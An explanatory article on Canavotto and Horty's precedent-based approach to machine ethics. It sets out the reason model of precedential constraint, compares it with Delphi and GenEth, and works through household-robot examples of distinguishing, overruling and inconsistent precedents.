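# Canavotto and Horty's precedent-based approach to machine ethics

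## The problem of giving a machine norms, and the proposal

Canavotto and Horty's precedent-based approach is a proposal in machine ethics, the field that studies how to design machines that act in ethically acceptable ways. Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty, philosophers at the University of Maryland, set it out in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*, a paper for the 2022 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They model it on the common law, the legal tradition of England, the United States and other countries, in which courts build up much of the law by deciding one dispute at a time. A machine built this way would take its norms (its standards for what it must, may and must not do) from decisions people have made in particular cases, and those decisions would bind it in later situations.

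A household robot needs a source for its norms and a way to represent them that a computer can use. Suppose a neighbour asks to borrow the ladder while the family is out, or a teenager asks the robot to keep quiet about a broken vase. These requests are minor, but each calls for a judgement about what is allowed, of a kind that people make all day without noticing. Horty discussed this sort of reasoning in a November 2023 talk on joint work with Canavotto. In the abstract, printed in the University of Maryland's *Ilaria and Jeff at workshop in York* (2023), he describes it as the reasoning robotic assistants would need "just to help us with simple tasks".

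### Rules, examples and mixtures of the two

Researchers usually classify the ways of giving a machine norms as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues credit this division to a 2005 paper by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach.

In a top-down approach, designers write the norms into the machine by hand, as explicit statements in a logical or programming language. One example, given by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), is Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's 2007 attempt to express the "laws" of different ethical systems in a logic programming language. A logic program consists of facts and rules, and the computer derives what follows from them. Anyone who can read the notation can therefore see which rule produced which decision.

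The drawback of a fixed list of rules is that its designers must foresee every way in which circumstances might matter. "Do not lend the family's things while the family is out" is usually a sensible rule, but not when a neighbour needs to borrow something to deal with a leaking ceiling. An exception for emergencies would cover the leak, but the designers would then have to define an emergency and decide whether the exception covers lending the car. Aristotle observed in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general even where no general statement is always correct, so someone must correct them when an unforeseen case arises. A machine with a fixed list of rules has no one on hand to make that correction.

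In a bottom-up approach, the machine instead learns norms from examples or experience. The best-known case is Delphi, a neural network released in 2021 by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Delphi takes a short description of a situation and returns a moral verdict. Without being given a rule about bears, it answered "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the final account of the project, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues explain that they took a language model already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, assembled from four existing datasets of crowdsourced answers.

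Jiang and colleagues gave two arguments for working from examples. First, hand-written rules fail when principles conflict. Lying to protect a loved one's feelings, for example, falls under both a norm against lying and a norm against hurting people one loves, and neither norm includes a way to rank the two. Second, designers who write principles have to put much of their own moral opinion into them, while a large collection of other people's judgements leaves less room for that. They traced their approach to John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 collecting many people's verdicts on many cases and looking for the underlying patterns.

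On examples held back from training, Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time. The general-purpose language models in the comparison scored between 60.2% (GPT-3) and 79.5% (GPT-4) without worked examples in the prompt. But these scores only measure agreement with the people who labelled the data, who were mainly educated, white Americans, according to Jiang and colleagues. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first version of their work, argues that even if the training succeeds perfectly, we should expect no more than a good imitation of a poll of that population.

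The public quickly found weaknesses in the system. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries to the online demonstration, and Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* collects some of the results. Spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were both okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. Visitors also easily elicited racist and sexist verdicts, and within days the site carried a disclaimer.

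Wrong answers like these are embarrassing, but it matters more for the argument here that nobody can find the norm behind them. What Delphi had learned about money and presents was spread over billions of numerical parameters, with no written rule that a designer could read or delete. Citing Canavotto and Horty's 2022 paper, Alcaraz and colleagues say the main pitfall of bottom-up systems is that it is unclear what normative information they have learned and how to make their decisions intelligible.

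Researchers have moved on from Delphi to testing general-purpose language models, but the standard they test against has changed less. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of such models, and object that existing evaluations mostly check whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. A high score on such a test doesn't show which norms, if any, produced the matching answers.

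Hybrid approaches represent norms symbolically and learn them from cases, in the hope of getting norms that people can read but don't have to write out in full beforehand. GenEth, by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, is an early and influential example. Experts in a domain first list its ethically relevant features, then decide a set of dilemmas in which those features conflict. In eldercare, the Andersons' own field, a patient might refuse a dose of medicine, and a robot must either accept the refusal or tell the doctor. Respect for the patient's choice favours accepting the refusal, while preventing harm favours telling the doctor. GenEth records, as numbers, how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, along with the experts' verdict on which action is better.

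GenEth then uses a technique called inductive logic programming to search for a general principle that gives the right verdict in every recorded dilemma. The principle is a list of conditions. One might be that telling the doctor is preferable whenever it prevents a large enough harm, even if it somewhat reduces the patient's autonomy. GenEth applies the principle to new choices between two actions, provided the same features matter there. In one test, ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%.

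Unlike Delphi's parameters, GenEth's principles are legible, and a user can trace a condition back to the dilemmas that produced it. The inductive step is the weak point, because many different principles fit the same handful of dilemmas. The principle that the search returns therefore contains more than the experts decided, and a further dilemma may show that the extra part was wrong. Someone can at least see what went wrong, because the principle is legible, but the machine is still acting on a generalisation that no expert endorsed as such.

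### Decisions as precedents

Canavotto and Horty's proposal also has the machine learn from decided cases, but without using an algorithm to infer a general principle from the verdicts. Instead of drawing up a code beforehand, people with the authority to do so decide particular situations as they come up and give their reasons. The machine stores these decisions and reasons as precedents, and whatever it does later must be consistent with them.

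The approach depends on a few terms, which the example of the borrowed ladder can introduce. Suppose the robot's owners, Ana and Tom, want it to handle requests to borrow things by deciding whether to lend or refuse. A *factor* is a feature of a situation that always favours the same decision. The neighbour's urgent need for the thing and record of bringing things back are factors in favour of lending. The thing's high price and the family's plan to use it that day are factors in favour of refusing.

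One Saturday Ruth from next door asks for the ladder because a blocked gutter is sending water through her ceiling. She has always returned what she borrowed, and the ladder was expensive. These three factors (urgent need, good record, expense) make up the *fact situation*, the set of factors present when a decision is needed. Ana tells the robot to lend the ladder because the need is urgent. A *reason* is a set of factors that all favour the same decision. Ana's reason contains only the urgent need, though she could have included Ruth's good record. The fact situation, the decision and the reason together form a *precedent case*, which the robot adds to its *case base*, the collection of precedent cases that binds later decisions.

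The robot has now learned that urgent need matters more than expense. If another neighbour urgently needs something expensive, and there is no other reason to refuse, the robot must lend it, even if this neighbour has no record of returning things. Had Ana said "because the need is urgent and Ruth always brings things back", her decision would have bound the robot only when both factors were present. This is why the approach requires reasons as well as verdicts. A dataset like Delphi's, which pairs situations with judgements, does not record the reasons for those judgements.

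Her decision also leaves many questions open, such as whether urgent need matters more than the family's own plan to use the ladder, since the family had no such plan that Saturday. Tom may be the one at home when that question arises, and he can decide it either way. His decision then goes into the case base and binds the robot too. It also binds Ana if she and Tom have agreed to respect each other's rulings. Over the months, these decisions build up a ranking of reasons by importance, which Horty calls a priority ordering. The formal version of this account, the reason model, defines exactly when a new decision is consistent with that ordering.

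Canavotto's abstract in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues 2023), the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, describes the result as a body of normative information built up in a way that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". Ana and Tom's household fits each part of this description. The norms grow one decision at a time, more than one person contributes to them, and whoever decides is looking at an actual request and its details. Being responsive to circumstances most directly answers the complaint against top-down rules, because nobody has to imagine the leaking ceiling in advance.

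The same abstract calls the approach hybrid. Hybrid systems in machine ethics often include machine learning, but this one, in its basic form, does not. The symbolic part is the vocabulary and the logic. Factors, reasons, decisions and cases are all explicit items that a person can read, and the rules for deriving constraints from them are fixed. The cases supply the content, namely which reasons outrank which. This ordering follows by definition from the recorded decisions, without statistical learning, and a single case is enough to establish a priority. Alcaraz and colleagues take a different hybrid approach, using an optimisation algorithm to estimate numerical weights for reasons from decided cases.

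Designers no longer have to say in advance how the considerations compare in every combination, which was the hard part of writing rules for the ladder. The system's vocabulary is still top-down. Somebody has to list the factors by hand, which most people could do in a few minutes, and say which decision each one favours. Somebody or something also has to recognise an urgent need when it arises.

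### Where the idea comes from

The logic predates its use in machine ethics. Horty has taught philosophy at Maryland since 1990, with affiliations in computer science. *Developing Logical Tools to Approach Ethical Choices*, a profile from the university's computing institute, UMIACS, lists *Reasons as Defaults* among four books by Horty. From about 2011, Horty worked on a puzzle in legal theory about how common-law courts can be bound by earlier decisions and yet remain free to respond to new facts. Building on a suggestion by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, and on techniques from the field of artificial intelligence and law, Horty proposed that a precedent binds later courts through its ranking of reasons rather than through a rule.

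Horty's 2015 paper *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes how courts generate a social priority ordering on reasons in a "piecemeal, distributed" fashion, a phrase that Canavotto's abstract uses eight years later. Horty also held that lawyers aren't the only people who reason this way, since parents who try to be consistent about bedtimes do much the same thing. The idea extends easily to a household robot, and the 2022 paper takes the first word of its title, "Piecemeal", from this earlier work.

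Canavotto came to the subject from logic, completing a doctorate at Amsterdam in 2020 on agency, norms and responsibility. Canavotto then joined Horty's department as a postdoctoral researcher and later became an assistant professor there. After the 2022 paper, Canavotto and Horty extended the legal model in two 2023 conference papers, one on hierarchies of concepts and one on intermediate factors, concepts that lie between the basic facts and the final decision. By April 2023 the machine-ethics project had a third member, Eric Pacuit, also a philosopher at Maryland, and a robot childminder as a test case.

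*The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, January 2025), a book about the common law, gives the fullest statement of the underlying theory. Horty is also one of the leaders of AXAIS, a project with the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis. According to the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF), the project's aims include translating large bodies of written norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain, and deriving complex norms from simple decisions. AXAIS adds language processing to the logic and legal reasoning, so it starts partly from rules that legislators have already written, whereas the robot in the ladder example starts from an empty case base.

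## How earlier decisions constrain a new one

Ana's ruling on the ladder required the robot to lend expensive things to other neighbours in urgent need, but it did not settle what to do when the family wants to use the ladder. The reason model is an exact test of what such a ruling requires in later cases. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022) states the model in four short definitions that require no mathematics beyond sets.

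### The definitions

Formally, a precedent case consists of a fact situation *X*, an outcome *s* and a rule *U* → *s*. *U* is the stated reason for the outcome, and all its factors must be present in *X*. The rule means that the factors in *U*, when present, give some reason to decide for *s*, though other reasons may outweigh it. In the ladder case, *X* is {urgent need, good record, expense}, *s* is lending, and *U* is {urgent need}.

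Every case ranks some reasons above others. Let *W* be any reason for the losing side and *V* any reason for the winning side. The case ranks *W* below *V* when *X* contains *W* and *V* contains *U*. In symbols:

*W* < *V* if and only if *W* ⊆ *X* and *U* ⊆ *V*

*W* has to come from *X* because Ana weighed only the considerations present on Saturday. *V* may be larger than *U* because, if urgent need alone was enough to outweigh the expense, urgent need and a good record must be enough too. But the ladder case doesn't rank expense below a good record on its own, since Ana never claimed that a good record would have been enough.

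A case base ranks *W* below *V* if at least one of its cases does. It is inconsistent if, for some pair of reasons, it ranks each below the other. The constraint on later decisions is then simple to state. Starting from a consistent case base, someone may decide a new situation for *s* because of *U* only if the case base remains consistent once it includes that decision. (Canavotto's paper goes on to drop the assumption of a consistent starting point, which real bodies of precedent often fail to meet.)

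An example in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) shows why consistency among precedents matters. One defendant loses a lawsuit, and a later defendant wins with a weaker case. The two precedents then require opposite decisions in a third lawsuit.

Applying the definition literally would be slow, because the number of possible reasons grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten factors on each side give 2¹⁰ reasons for each outcome, and so 2²⁰ (just over a million) pairs to compare. Canavotto uses a shortcut from earlier work on the model, which considers only the reasons people gave for their decisions. Two cases with opposite outcomes conflict exactly when each one's stated reason was present in the other's fact situation. A machine with a consistent case base can therefore check a new decision by comparing it once with each precedent that went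 the other way.

### Emma and Max

Horty (2025) introduces the theory in *The Logic of Precedent* with a household example. Jack and Jo have agreed to treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. Emma, who has just turned nine, has done her chores and her homework but hasn't finished dinner. She asks Jo if she can stay up and watch TV, and Jo says yes because Emma is now nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same thing. Max has done his chores but has finished neither his dinner nor his homework.

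The example uses four factors. Being nine or over and having done the chores favour staying up, while an unfinished dinner and unfinished homework favour refusing. Emma's fact situation contains all of these except the unfinished homework, and Jo's only reason is that Emma is nine or over. Max's fact situation contains all four.

Jack can refuse to let Max stay up if his reason is the unfinished homework. Emma had finished hers, so Jo never ranked unfinished homework against age. The unfinished dinner alone isn't a permissible reason, because Emma hadn't finished her dinner either and Jo let her stay up because of her age. That decision ranked age above an unfinished dinner. Refusing Max because of his dinner would rank them the other way and make the case base inconsistent.

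When Jack refuses because of homework, he is distinguishing Max's case from Emma's, that is, deciding it differently because it has a relevant feature that hers lacked. Courts often do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of someone who receives trust property that the trustee had no right to give away. A court rules that the recipient must return the property because they paid nothing for it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing, but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let this recipient keep it without rejecting the earlier ruling.

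A difference between the two children helps Jack only if his reason for refusing includes it. Max's homework is unfinished, but if Jack refuses because of dinner alone, his decision still conflicts with Jo's. Jack is also bound by Jo's view of dinners, even if he thinks she was wrong. In the encyclopedia's terms, a precedent has practical authority, meaning that it binds because someone with the right to decide did so, whether or not the decision was correct.

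Jack can still let Max stay up. Emma's case restricts the grounds on which he can refuse, but it does not require a particular answer. Canavotto proves that every situation has at least one permitted decision, so the precedents either require one outcome or leave the choice open.

### How far a decision reaches

Four factors can combine into sixteen fact situations, and nine of these have factors on both sides. In the other seven there is nothing to weigh. A case base settles a situation if only one outcome there would be consistent with the earlier decisions. Emma's case settles two of the nine: a child of nine or over who hasn't finished dinner but has no unfinished homework may stay up, whether or not the chores are done. The chores make no difference because Jo didn't mention them.

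If Jack then refuses Max because of the homework alone, the nine situations stand as follows.

| | Dinner unfinished | Homework unfinished | Both unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nine or over** | Stay up | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Chores done** | Open | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Nine or over, chores done** | Stay up (Emma) | Refuse | Refuse (Max) |

Two decisions have settled eight of the nine cases. The only one still open is that of a child under nine who has done the chores but not finished dinner.

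Now suppose that Jack refuses because of the homework and the dinner together. This is also permitted, since Emma's situation didn't contain both. But his decision settles only the right-hand column, so the middle column is open again and the total falls from eight to five. Jack gives the same answer in the same circumstances, but his longer reason leaves open three other situations that the shorter one would have settled. For example, if Max eats his dinner tomorrow and skips his homework again, his parents can decide either way, whereas the shorter reason would have obliged them to refuse.

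*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), which translates the reason model into another logic, states the general rule that a precedent's outcome carries over to every situation that includes the stated reason and contains no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. Each factor added to the reason therefore halves the number of situations the decision governs. Jack's refusal governs six of the nine situations if he mentions only the homework, and three if he also mentions the dinner.

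A person who gives a fuller explanation makes a smaller commitment, which may seem backwards. If a parent says only "because you haven't done your homework", a robot that takes this literally will conclude that the unfinished homework outweighs everything in the child's favour that day. People don't usually choose their words with that in mind.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judgments are long, discursive texts that very rarely identify the rule they rest on, so later courts have to work it out. In one famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The ruling could be read as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any article that could injure someone if carelessly made. The reason model can't calculate anything until someone chooses among these readings.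 Someone building a case base for a machine must therefore ask for more precise reasons than courts normally give.

### Narrower and wider kinds of constraint

The most cautious way to read a precedent, known as the a fortiori model or result model, is to ignore the stated reason and look only at the facts and the outcome. A precedent then binds only if the new situation is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning that it contains all the factors that favoured that side and no new ones against it. On this model, Emma's case settles only her own situation out of the nine. It no longer covers a nine-year-old who has left both dinner and chores undone, because that child's case is weaker than Emma's.

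The a fortiori model is the special case of the reason model in which everyone always cites every factor in favour of their decision. It is also the natural fallback when nobody has recorded any reasons, as long as the facts of each case are available as factors. Asking Jo for her reason doubled what the household could learn from her decision.

The strict view, which Horty calls the serious rule model, is the other extreme. It holds that a precedent binds whenever its reason is present, whatever else is true. On this view, Jo has in effect made a rule that children aged nine or over can stay up. The rule settles six of the nine situations, including Max's, so Jack has to let Max watch TV. Jack could avoid this only by overruling Jo, if he had the authority.

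Most legal theorists favour something in between, which Horty calls the standard model. Precedents set rules, but later courts can modify a rule to keep it from applying where it shouldn't. Joseph Raz, drawing on earlier work by A. W. B. Simpson, argued that these rules still constrain courts because courts can modify them only within limits. They may narrow a rule by adding restrictions, but the narrowed rule must still support the outcome of the case it came from and of any later case that relied on it.

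Jack can therefore change Jo's rule to "children nine or over can stay up, unless they haven't finished their homework". He can't change it to "girls can stay up". That would stop Max from staying up, but it would also let a seven-year-old girl stay up, which the old rule didn't. He also can't change it to "children nine or over who have finished their dinner can stay up", which is narrower than Jo's rule but would have sent Emma to bed.

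These conditions give the right answers, but it is hard to see why a court that sees how to improve a rule should make only improvements of this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the unclear rationale for this limit among the difficulties for the view that precedents are rules.

*Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* proves Horty's main formal result, that the standard model and the reason model are equivalent and so permit exactly the same decisions. In the example, both models rule out Jack's refusing Max over dinner. The refusal would require a rule that no longer let Emma stay up, and it would also reverse Jo's ranking of dinner and age. Raz and Simpson's conditions make more sense as a way of respecting every ranking that earlier courts have established than as seemingly arbitrary instructions for editing a text.

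Although the two models are equivalent, the choice between them makes a practical difference for a machine. A robot that followed the standard model would have to revise Jo's rule when Jack made his decision, and perhaps revise it again the week after. With the reason model, it can store both decisions exactly as the parents made them and work out the ordering when needed.

### The case for following the rule

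Some legal theorists think that courts should have no power to distinguish. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Alexander and Sherwin (2004) argue that because judges make mistakes, there will be fewer errors overall if later judges treat the rules from earlier decisions as authoritative. If judges reasoned perfectly, an earlier decision would deserve only the weight it naturally carries in moral reasoning. Alexander and Sherwin also reject compromises in which judges reason from the results of past cases. They concede that their model seems resistant to change, and discuss overruling as one way to deal with this.

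The argument has some force in a household with a robot. "Children nine or over can stay up" is easy to follow and check, and Max can predict what will happen when he asks. Once Jack is allowed to distinguish, he can make mistakes, or look for a distinction because he is tired and wants the children in bed.

Horty replies that courts are ranking reasons, not making rules and then tampering with them. The shared ordering combines the values of many decision-makers, and Horty claims only that this is one sensible way to combine them, not that it is the best.

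That is a good reply to the charge that distinguishing is arbitrary. It is a weaker reply to the point about mistakes, because a shared ordering can be consistent and still contain bad rankings. Whether strict rules would produce fewer errors depends on whether Jo is less likely to be wrong about situations she hasn't seen yet than Jack is about the one in front of him. In this example, Jack seems less likely to be wrong. Jo was answering a question about a child who had done her homework, and there is no reason to think she meant to settle what happens when a child hasn't. If the rule were carefully drafted and the later judge were careless, strict rules could easily produce fewer errors.

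Not everyone shares Horty's view that people also reason this way outside the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, individuals normally feel free to reconsider, while institutions treat past decisions as binding whether or not they were right. Jack and Jo differ slightly from ordinary individuals because their agreement makes them a small institution. A robot that takes instructions from several people has no reason to hold Jack to what Jo said unless those people have some agreement of this kind.

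A system can use more than one kind of constraint. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) describes an earlier formal model in which decisions from higher courts bind much more tightly than those from courts at the same level. A family could likewise hold its robot strictly to the parents' rules while leaving the parents free to distinguish. But a robot that followed Jo's rule strictly would have let Max stay up without asking anyone.

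## Building, explaining and correcting the body of decisions

Jack could use his own judgement in cases that Jo's rulings didn't settle. A robot has no such judgement, so it needs a way to get rulings from people and to tell when it has enough of them to act.

Canavotto and Horty's own test case is a robot childminder. *Towards a generalized Reason Model* (Thölke 2024), a thesis written in Vienna with feedback from Canavotto, outlines how their 2022 paper uses this example and a second one, choosing between possible recipients of a donor organ. The system Canavotto and Horty envisage first gathers cases by observing people or by using machine learning to extract facts from documents. It then encodes the cases in a logical notation, and a reasoning program works out how they constrain new decisions.

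Building such a robot would require a more detailed procedure, and the logic of the reason model suggests one. An imaginary family can illustrate it: Nina and Sam, their six-year-old son Leo, and Leo's grandmother Rosa, who comes on Wednesdays.

### Collecting the decisions

The robot has to decide whether Leo may play outside, and the family starts by listing the factors. Having an older child for company and having been indoors all day favour letting him out, while a cold and approaching darkness favour keeping him in. Each factor must favour the same decision every time, so "rain" would be a bad choice in a family that sometimes keeps children in because of it and sometimes sends them out to jump in puddles.

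A factor can also be too broad. If "cold" covers both a runny nose and a fever, Nina may sensibly let Leo out with the first and keep him in with the second, and her rulings will look contradictory. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, found this problem in a dataset of legal cases about drug searches of cars. The factor "vehicle contents suggest drugs" covered a strong smell of marijuana, but also a faint odour or some syringes. The government won some cases on this factor alone and lost others in which this factor and several more favoured it. Splitting the factor into two levels of strength would probably remove the contradiction.

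Next, the family decides whose rulings count. If Nina and Sam leave Rosa out, the robot will phone them at work every Wednesday. If they include her on equal terms, her rulings will bind them too. They could also let her rulings bind the robot but not the parents. A bad choice will lead to too many phone calls or to family arguments.

The robot then waits for a case that the precedents don't settle. On Monday Leo has a cold and has been indoors all day, and his older cousin offers to take him to the playground. There are no precedents yet, so the robot asks Sam, who is at home. Morello and Ciabattoni instead imagine users filling in questionnaires that each describe one situation. The robot would then interrupt people less, but someone would have to think up the situations beforehand. A robot that learned by watching would see Sam keep Leo in but wouldn't learn why.

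Sam says that Leo must stay in because he has a cold, and the robot records the three factors, the decision and the reason. If people give reasons that are too short, the robot will later apply their rulings to cases they didn't mean to cover, and if the reasons are too long, it will keep asking what seems to be the same question. The robot could reduce both problems by telling Sam what his ruling commits the family to before storing it.

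The robot also checks Sam's ruling for consistency with earlier ones. If it conflicts with an earlier case, the robot should show Sam that case and let him change his reason, change his decision or try to get the earlier case overruled. If the robot stored the ruling without comment, nobody would notice the conflict until much later.

From then on, the robot acts alone only where the precedents require a particular decision. Sam's ruling settles six of the nine situations with factors on both sides, all those in which Leo has a cold. With ten factors on each side, there are 1,046,529 such situations, and a ruling that one factor outweighs three opposing factors settles about 0.3% of them. Most of these situations will never arise in any one house, but the robot may still have to ask many questions.

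When nobody answers the phone, the robot needs a default, such as keeping Leo in, and it must not store that choice as a precedent. Otherwise the robot's own stopgaps would start to bind the family.

### Whose values the ordering contains

Norms built up this way are piecemeal, distributed and responsive to circumstances, like those in Ana and Tom's household. They also combine several people's values, as Horty argues. Each person settles the questions they face while respecting what the others have settled, so the ordering can contain some of Nina's priorities and some of Sam's.

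But the ordering depends on who gets asked first. Suppose Nina and Rosa both think that company matters more than a cold. If Nina had been at home on Monday, she would have let Leo go because his cousin was with him, and Sam would have had to respect that. Instead, Sam's ranking binds all three, although two of them reject it. Unless the family overrules it, the first person's ranking of two reasons stands even if most of the others disagree.

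The details of the first case matter too. Sam's ruling put the cold above both company and a day indoors, so it settled six situations. Nina's would have put company above only the cold, and would have settled only two. An early ruling can therefore settle more situations just because its case happened to include more reasons for the losing side.

None of this refutes Horty's modest claim that precedent is one sensible way to combine values. Leo gets the same answer whichever parent is at home, and Sam will have to follow Nina on other questions. If each parent rules first about equally often, neither will always get their way. But if Sam works from home, he will make most of the early rulings. The family could treat the first ruling on any new comparison as provisional until both parents confirm it, though they would have to answer more questions. This may be excessive for trips to the playground,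 but it seems the minimum for donor organs, since a patient could reasonably object to losing a kidney because of who happened to rule first.

### What the robot can explain

On Tuesday Leo still has a cold, and his cousin offers to take him out again, but this time he hasn't been indoors all day. The robot keeps him in and can explain its decision completely. Its reason is the cold, which ranks above company. The precedent for that ranking is Sam's decision on Monday to keep Leo in, when there was even more reason to let him out.

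The explanation can stay this short however many cases the robot has stored. Canavotto's *Inconsistent Precedents and Deontic Logic*, in the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues 2023), shows that precedents require a decision exactly when at least one of them supports it and none supports the opposite decision. In a consistent case base, precedents never support both decisions in the same situation, so the robot only has to cite one precedent that supports its decision.

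Thölke reports Canavotto and Horty's argument that normative information is easy to verify and understand when it takes the form of individual decisions. The argument is convincing for a single decision but less so for the whole case base, because Nina could read two hundred decisions and still not foresee what they together require in a new situation. She would probably learn more by describing some situations to the robot and asking what it would do.

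An explanation of this kind also doesn't show that keeping Leo in was right. Ciabattoni and colleagues report that a working group that included Canavotto discussed this difference at the Dagstuhl seminar. Most participants agreed to distinguish explanation, which describes how a system reached its decision, from justification, which is an argument that the decision is reasonable or normatively acceptable. They also distinguished explication, which aims to make the user understand how the system behaves, but they disagreed substantially about the exact definitions.

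The robot can justify its decision in the limited sense of showing that it complies with the family's rulings. But suppose Sam kept Leo in because he wrongly believes that fresh air makes colds worse. The robot's explanation is still accurate, even though the ruling it cites was made for a bad reason. Sam might also have mentioned the cold only because he didn't trust the cousin and preferred not to say so, in which case the robot has no record of his real reason. Nina can still use the explanation to identify the particular ruling she would need to dispute.

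### Distinguishing and overruling

If Nina accepts Sam's ruling but thinks it applies too broadly, she can add a case that distinguishes it. Suppose Leo has a cold on the day of his best friend's garden party, and his cousin can take him. Nina adds "party" to the list of factors and lets him go because of the party. Sam wasn't considering a party on Monday, so her ruling is consistent with his. It changes what the robot does only when there is a party.

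This works only if the old records are right about the new factor. The robot will treat Monday's case as one without a party, since nobody recorded one. If the cousin had been taking Leo to a party and Sam knew it, Sam had already given the cold priority over a party. Someone would have to correct Monday's record, and Nina's ruling would then conflict with it.

Distinguishing doesn't help if Nina convinces Sam that he was wrong about colds. When Leo has a cold and his cousin for company, and nothing else is relevant, the family has no new feature to point to. They have to overrule Monday's decision, so that it no longer binds. *When Precedents Clash* includes overruling in its formal model, and also withdraws binding force from decisions made *per incuriam*, meaning that the court overlooked an authority it should have followed.

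Overruling can affect verdicts that nobody wanted to change. Suppose that one evening, before Sam changed his mind, the cousin came by while Sam was away. Leo was well and hadn't been indoors all day, but Nina kept him in because it was getting dark. The parents now overrule Monday's decision and replace it with the opposite one, that Leo could have gone because he had company. The table shows what the precedents require before and after the change.

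| | Cold | Getting dark | Cold and getting dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | In → out | In | In |
| **Indoors all day** | In → open | Open | In → open |
| **Company, indoors all day** | In → out | Open | In → open |

Two verdicts have changed from in to out, as the parents intended. Nina's ruling about the dark still settles two situations, including one that Sam's ruling also used to settle. But three other situations are now open, although nobody had complained about them. A verdict survives overruling only if another precedent supports it. The robot can at least work out the consequences in advance and show the parents this table before they commit.

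Copies of the old ruling can also cause trouble. Suppose Rosa had kept Leo in on Wednesday because of his cold, against her own judgement, only because Sam's ruling required it. If the robot stored her decision as another precedent, that precedent would still support Sam's ranking after the parents had rejected the ranking. Canavotto's paper in Maranhão and colleagues proves that a decision adds nothing to the priority ordering if an existing precedent already supports it. This suggests that the robot can simply log Rosa's decision without making it a precedent.

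The family also has to decide who may overrule an earlier decision. If either parent can do so at will, their promise to respect each other's rulings means little, but if both must agree, Sam can block the correction of his own mistakes.

### When the precedents already conflict

Checking each ruling as it comes in can keep one family's case base consistent, but it does not help a manufacturer who combines the records of many families. Thölke points out that parents from different families are very unlikely to agree on everything, and Morello and Ciabattoni add that even one person may decide a borderline case differently on different days. The definition of constraint in the original reason model permits only decisions that leave the case base consistent. If the case base is already inconsistent, no new decision can do that, so the robot would not be allowed to let Leo out or to keep him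 in.

Canavotto develops a solution that Horty had briefly suggested in 2011, which is to require only that a new decision create no new inconsistencies. Let inc(Γ) be the set of inconsistencies in a case base Γ, meaning the pairs of reasons that it ranks both ways. Someone may then decide a situation *X* for side *s* because of reason *U* if and only if

inc(Γ ∪ {⟨*X*, *U* → *s*, *s*⟩}) ⊆ inc(Γ)

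Canavotto illustrates this with people who have moved abroad and want to change their tax domicile. Mr A had a permanent job in the new country but had spent only a month there, and his home country won because of the short stay. Mrs B also had a permanent job and a short stay, plus a bank account in the new country, and she won because of the job. The two precedents rank the job and the short stay in opposite orders.

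Mr C now applies. He has a permanent job abroad and has spent only a month there, but unlike Mrs B he owns a house in his home country. Despite the contradiction, he has to lose. Mr A's case established that a permanent job doesn't outweigh a short stay, and the house weakens Mr C's position further. Mrs B's case doesn't help him, because it didn't rank a job above a short stay and a house together. A decision in his favour would add that ranking and create a new inconsistency.

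In general, the model forbids a decision if at least one precedent conflicts with it and none supports it. A precedent supports a new decision if it had the same outcome, its stated reason is part of the new decision's reason, and its facts included every opposing factor in the new case. A computer can check this with at most two comparisons for each stored case.

Canavotto proves that, even with an inconsistent case base, every situation has at least one permitted decision and nobody is required to decide both ways. If the case base is consistent, the new definition gives the same results as the old one. Canavotto returned to the subject in a 2025 journal article, *Reasoning with Inconsistent Precedents*.

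The contradiction between Mr A's and Mrs B's cases therefore has limited effect, but it matters when precedents support both sides of the same new situation. In the words of Canavotto's paper in Maranhão and colleagues, the model then "basically ignores the conflicting requirements" and permits either decision. That is reasonable for a court, which can go on to decide, but it is a problem for a robot that asks whenever the precedents leave a choice. Every permitted decision in such a situation already has a precedent supporting it, so, by the result that applied to Rosa's ruling, it adds nothing to the ordering. Even after Nina answers the question, the robot will have to ask it again the next time the situation arises.

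The family could end the loop by overruling one of the conflicting precedents or by giving some people's rulings priority over others'. *When Precedents Clash* identifies conditions under which the hierarchy of courts and the order in which decisions were made are enough to resolve such conflicts. The robot could also count precedents. Canavotto suggests preferring a decision to its rival if fewer precedents conflict with it and at least as many support it.

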